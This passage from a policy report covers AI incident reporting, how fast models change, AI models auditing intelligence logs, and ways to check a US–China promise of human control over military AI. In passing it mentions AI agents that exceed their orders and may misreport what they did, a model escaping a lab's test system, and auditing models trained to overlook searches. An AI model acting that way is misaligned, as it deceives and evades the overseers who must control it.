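Companies may soon have to report such incidents to Canberra. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notifying was currently at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), though headlines made the change sound more definite. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, but it would probably do little about a foreign army or intelligence agency.

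States have accepted duties to report accidents before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. In 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Sweden had detected the fallout from Chernobyl within two days, before Moscow admitted anything. An intrusion by an AI agent may go undetected outside the state that caused it, so the victim depends much more on being told.

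A similar duty for AI agents would need to start when a state first suspects an incident. Otherwise the state could spend four weeks checking the facts before reporting, as OpenAI did. It would also need a named office to receive reports, with someone reading them at night and at weekends. Most importantly, the duty would have to oblige states to search their own agents' records. OpenAI could not have reported the breach in June because it had not searched its records.

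A state would still be tempted to keep quiet about accidents. Reporting an intrusion by an intelligence agency's AI agent would reveal what the agency was interested in and perhaps how it gets into networks, and the victim might never have found out otherwise. Governments could reduce the temptation by agreeing to treat accidents leniently if the responsible state reports them promptly. American aviation regulators do this for pilots, who can avoid a penalty for many unintentional violations by reporting them within ten days. Between rivals, leniency would also benefit a state that intruded deliberately and, expecting to be caught, reported it as an accident.

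### Reviews every few years, models every few weeks

Models also change faster than governments review them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of language model capabilities. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

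At that pace, about 22 models would take the lead between one three-yearly review of the Data Privacy Framework and the next. President Trump ordered annual reviews of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and about seven models would take the lead between one of those and the next. Nearly two would do so in the 90 days he allowed for updating the directive.

The index measures public models, not military systems, and it probably overstates how often capabilities change in ways that matter. Epoch names a new leader whenever a model's estimated score exceeds the previous best. In April 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro after seven weeks, with a score of 161.3 against 157.9, although the margins of error overlapped. Epoch says that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

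An army doesn't switch suppliers whenever a different company has the best model, but a single supplier can release new models just as often. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with five newer versions between August 2025 and April 2026, an average of one every 52 days, according to release dates in Epoch's data. Classified networks have usually lagged behind public releases because officials have to approve each new model. To close this gap, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for the latest models to be available to its staff within 30 days of public release.

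Reviewers could examine the procedure for changing models instead of each model, since the procedure changes more slowly than the software. They would ask who approves a new version, which tests it must pass and who can withdraw it. But a department can have a sound procedure and not follow it, so reviewers would still need to check some of the changes it had approved. A state could also agree to notify its partners whenever it replaced a model that handles targeting or surveillance, and let them call a review then.

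### AI as an auditor

AI may also help verifiers. OpenAI's search for other misbehaving agents covers around 50 petabytes of data, far more than its staff could read. Its models are helping with the review, on about 7,000 processors and at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age.

Auditing an intelligence agency's search logs would be a natural next use. Software running one search a second would make about 30 million a year. If 300 of them broke the rules, a random sample of 300 searches, which is enough to reveal a common abuse, would have about a 0.3% chance of including even one. An auditing model could read them all. If it caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged one lawful search in a thousand, it would pass 270 real violations and about 30,000 false alarms to human reviewers. At five minutes each, one person could review these in a little over a year.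 Reviewing every search by hand at the same speed would take more than 1,200 people a year.

The inspectors would have to know that the model caught 90%. They could plant violations in the log and count how many it found. The same 3/n rule applies, so a model that found all 300 planted violations might still miss about 1% of similar violations. It might miss a much larger share of a kind the inspectors had not thought to plant.

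This works between governments only if both sides trust the auditing model. The inspected state would worry that a foreign model might leak the names in its logs, while the inspecting state would worry that its host had trained a domestic model to overlook certain searches. Fujimoto and Benz call a computing system that every participating nation trusted with sensitive measurements "an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge". Each side could instead run its own model on the same sealed log in a jointly guarded data centre, and a small joint panel could examine the searches on which the models disagreed. The panel would still see some secrets, but far fewer than inspectors who read the whole log.

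The inspected state would also supply the log, and could leave searches out or add text designed to mislead the auditor. It could have a language model write a plausible justification for every search, which would once have taken a large staff. The record therefore has to come from equipment that the searching software cannot alter, since an agent that had exceeded its orders might not give an accurate account of what it did.

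Domestic watchdogs could start using auditing models sooner. An inspector general already has clearance to read an agency's logs and would not need a foreign government's agreement to run a model on them. A foreign state would still have to trust the inspector general, but the audit would cover every recorded search instead of a sample of a few hundred.

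## How could the US–China understanding on human control be checked?

Washington and Beijing have not yet published a common text of their newest promise about military AI, so anyone who wants to check it must first work out what they promised. They are still a long way from auditing each other's targeting records.

### What each side said about Shenzhen

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The claim that they agreed on military AI comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was on the trip and spoke to CNBC the next day. According to The Straits Times, he said that people should always have a part in "any military decisions" made by SI, and that nobody should let SI act autonomously in "major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. He later said that "no major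 military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different promises. A rule about "any military decisions" covers small decisions, which a rule against autonomy in "major military actions" leaves out. A rule about launching an operation would let a general give the order and leave the rest to software. Bessent used the three interchangeably, as people do when they summarise a conversation without a written text.

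The official Chinese account is a report for the state news agency Xinhua by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He does not refer to weapons or armed forces. The statement about AI is part of Xi's own remarks. A separate paragraph lists what both sides agreed, chiefly to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability, and does not mention AI.

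Xi had used much the same words at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he calls for humans to keep control of AI technology and for both countries to prevent its misuse. The Chinese accounts alone do not show that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to anything new about war.

Later statements have clarified little. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, confirmed that the point appeared in no written statement after the talks. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits, but said they had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to the Hong Kong report by 張, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and the White House did not answer a request for more detail (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and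 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). No Chinese official appears to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version in public, which could mean either that the agreement is real or that China, as host, did not want to contradict its guest.

### Two promises side by side

Unlike an agreement with terms, the Shenzhen understanding has no shared wording that each side can hold the other to. Nor does a breach by one side release the other, as it often would under such an agreement. Bessent described a limit on military action, while Xi described a general aim for AI, so each government can keep its own version while breaking the other's.

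Neither version is strictly stronger than the other. "Control" requires more than "involved" in one respect, since an officer who only receives information from a machine is involved but not in control. But an army could say that its targeting software is under human control because someone can switch it off, even if nobody is involved in choosing its targets. The only case both versions rule out is the extreme one, a large attack by a machine that no person ordered or could stop.

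The two governments have described other meetings differently this year. In September the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the American side had adopted, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In November Xinhua used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. After the May summit in Beijing, the White House named rare earths as a concern and the main Chinese account did not, as CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out. An American announcement of what both leaders accepted is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing thinks it accepted, though this pattern does not show that Bessent was wrong, because Chinese accounts are selective too.

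Bessent is also an unusual official to announce a military promise. He leads on relations with China and worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng to create a dialogue on AI (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), but neither official commands troops. Trump and Xi command their countries' armed forces, and neither has announced an order putting the understanding into effect.

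### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The same two governments left a better record two years earlier. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their own accounts and attributed it to both leaders, so its wording did not depend on one official's memory. It was still a political statement without inspections.

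The Lima wording was also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who had four minutes to act on a false warning produced by software would still meet it. In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a broader document. It called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, which covers the warning systems and analysis that a leader would rely on. China did not endorse it, though its reasons may have concerned other parts of the document.

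Neither government announced any means of checking the Lima statement, and no check has become public since. They could have asked each other about it in their official dialogue on AI, which Fudan University traces to the presidents' meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May, but the governments announced no second round before Biden left office. In May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to "launch" an intergovernmental dialogue (The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*).

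Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, which contained the American rule closest to the Lima statement. Congress had declared in the defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. A Chinese analyst who compared American texts from 2024 and 2026 would therefore find weaker rules but no breach. An American analyst would have even less to compare. China states that its Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, also controls its nuclear weapons, but it has published no rule on AI in that chain of command.

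### Eight versions of one promise

"Major", "involved" and "decision" each have at least two plausible meanings. An internal manual or a reply to a direct question could show which meanings a government uses, but checking whether it keeps the promise under those meanings requires different evidence.

| Term | Possible meaning | Evidence that would support compliance | Evidence that would refute it |
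|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Needs approval from the president or the Central Military Commission | Signed orders for operations at that level | A campaign that began with no such order |
| Major | Could kill many people or start a fight between the two states | Rules that refer any such strike to a person, whatever its size | A deadly strike with no operator on record |
| Involved | Someone could have stopped the machine | A staffed console and a working link throughout | Shots fired while the link was down |
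| Involved | Someone reviewed and approved the action | Approval times long enough for a review, and some refusals | More strikes than the staff could have reviewed |
| Decision | The order to begin an operation | An order dated before the first shot | Shots before any order |
| Decision | Each later choice of target as well | An approval for every target | Strikes on targets that nobody had approved |

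The promise has eight possible versions, because each of its three terms has two meanings. Suppose a regional commander sends 40 armed drones to patrol an exclusion zone at sea for a week. On the third day, the software on one drone classifies a patrol ship as hostile and shows the officer on watch a ten-second countdown. The officer does not press the stop button, and the drone sinks the ship, killing its crew of 100.

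The promise covers the sinking if "major" refers to a decision's consequences, but not if it refers to the level of approval, because a regional commander ordered the patrol. If "decision" means only the order to begin, a person made it. If it includes the choice of each target, whether a person was "involved" depends on the officer's ten seconds, and he was involved in the sense that he could have stopped the shot. The sinking breaks the promise only if all three terms have their stricter meaning, which is one of eight possible combinations. Under the other seven, the state that owned the drone could truthfully claim to have kept its word.

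The two governments could also reach different verdicts on the sinking by applying their own published definitions. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is stricter on this point. It counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so under Bessent's wording about autonomy the sinking would be a breach, provided it was "major". China's 2018 definition of a fully autonomous weapon requires that nobody can stop it once it starts, and somebody could have stopped this one.

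Outsiders would not know about the countdown. They would have radar tracks, perhaps wreckage, and perhaps a record of radio traffic between the drone and its control station. Traffic just before the shot would suggest that the link was working, but that is enough to show a human was "involved" only if the word means that someone could have stopped the shot.

### Five steps, from least to most intrusive

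The two armed forces have tried some of these steps before. In late 2014 their defence ministries signed a voluntary memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. Its annexes covered announcing new security policies and observing each other's exercises, and in 2015 they added one on communicating in a crisis. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled or suspended several military talks. The two sides resumed them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Any step that needs regular meetings could be interrupted in the same way, probably when it is most needed.

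**Published doctrine** would require the least of each state, because each writes the text itself and chooses what to leave out. Each would publish a rule naming the operations that need human approval and the rank of the person who must give it. The United States could include the rule in the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and the order that sets it up could include the rule. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in warfare, but Congress has not passed them. A statute would be much harder to withdraw than a directive. China publishes defence white papers but keeps its operational regulations secret, so it would have to change its practice more. If Washington issued a revised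 directive that fell short of Bessent's words, Beijing could see that from the published text.

The two states could **exchange definitions** in confidence. They would get further by judging cases than by debating what "major" means. Each could write answers to the same 20 scenarios, including the patrol drone, and they could swap them simultaneously so that neither could adjust its replies. The exchange would show where they disagreed, and officials could then work on those cases. However, each state would learn where the other's threshold lies and might operate just below it. A state could also give a strict answer and ignore it in practice, since the exchange would reveal only what each side meant.

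Officials already have a forum for this in the new dialogue, which Bessent said on 10 November would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to the same article, a fourth Trump–Xi meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Shenzhen action plan could also include a sentence on military AI, which would put the understanding in writing for the first time.

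Under **notification of incidents**, a state reports its own failures. In September the two governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", in the words of the White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent later said that the channel should let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons, since Bessent's description would easily fit a model that escapes from a laboratory's test system but might not fit a drone that sinks a ship.

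The two governments would also have to make sure that somebody answers when the other side calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

Either side might hide its own breaches, but the other could check its reports against sensor data. Suppose Beijing reported 12 incidents over several years and American sensors independently recorded 8, including 6 of those 12. Beijing would have reported three-quarters of the incidents that Washington already knew about. If that rate held for all incidents, the true total would be about 16, and Beijing would have left out about 4. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and it is probably too low, because a spectacular incident is both easier to detect and harder to leave unreported. Even so, a reporting channel would give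 each side some evidence of what the other was leaving out, which an announcement from Shenzhen cannot do.

**Observed exercises** would show foreign officers how many operators control how many drones, but the host might behave differently when it knows they are watching. American law is also an obstacle. Since 1999 it has barred the Pentagon from exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a security risk through inappropriate exposure to joint combat operations, surveillance and other advanced capabilities, though it exempts search and rescue and humanitarian work. Chinese ships took part in RIMPAC, a large American-led naval exercise, in 2014 and 2016, but Washington withdrew China's invitation in 2018. Both militaries might accept a demonstration of only the approval step, using an invented target and an obsolete drone, but it would prove little about current weapons.

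**Shared decision logs** come last because they would expose sensors, reaction times and staffing, which are dangerous to reveal to a rival. Neither government is likely to open such records now. They could start by sealing their logs and opening one by consent after an incident. In the patrol-drone case, the log would show the countdown and the officer's inaction, but the two governments would still need agreed definitions to decide whether that was a breach.

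### Reassurance or false confidence?

Bessent regards the Shenzhen understanding as one of the main results of Trump's trip. He argues that human involvement in major operations has "nothing to do with competition", so the two countries can agree on it while racing to build better models. On this view, neither leader wants a machine to start a war, and the promise needs little policing. Before the summit, he said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned Americans to have no illusions about their differences with China.

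Some specialists value the process more than the wording. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a contributor listed the start of institution-building among the May summit's "profound yet less eye-catching achievements". A vague statement lets officials raise the subject, but the Lima statement did too, and no talks followed.

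Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, shares the aim but worries about the missing limits. He told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Unless governments define which decisions humans must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces a change, and wants researchers to work out beforehand how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

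An ambiguous promise can create false confidence because each government can assume that the other shares its interpretation. A government that has announced the promise as a success also has a motive not to look for breaches. The danger is greatest in a crisis. If Washington believed that a person authorizes every major Chinese attack, it would probably mistake a software error for a deliberate attack, which would give it more reason to retaliate than if the two presidents had never discussed human control.
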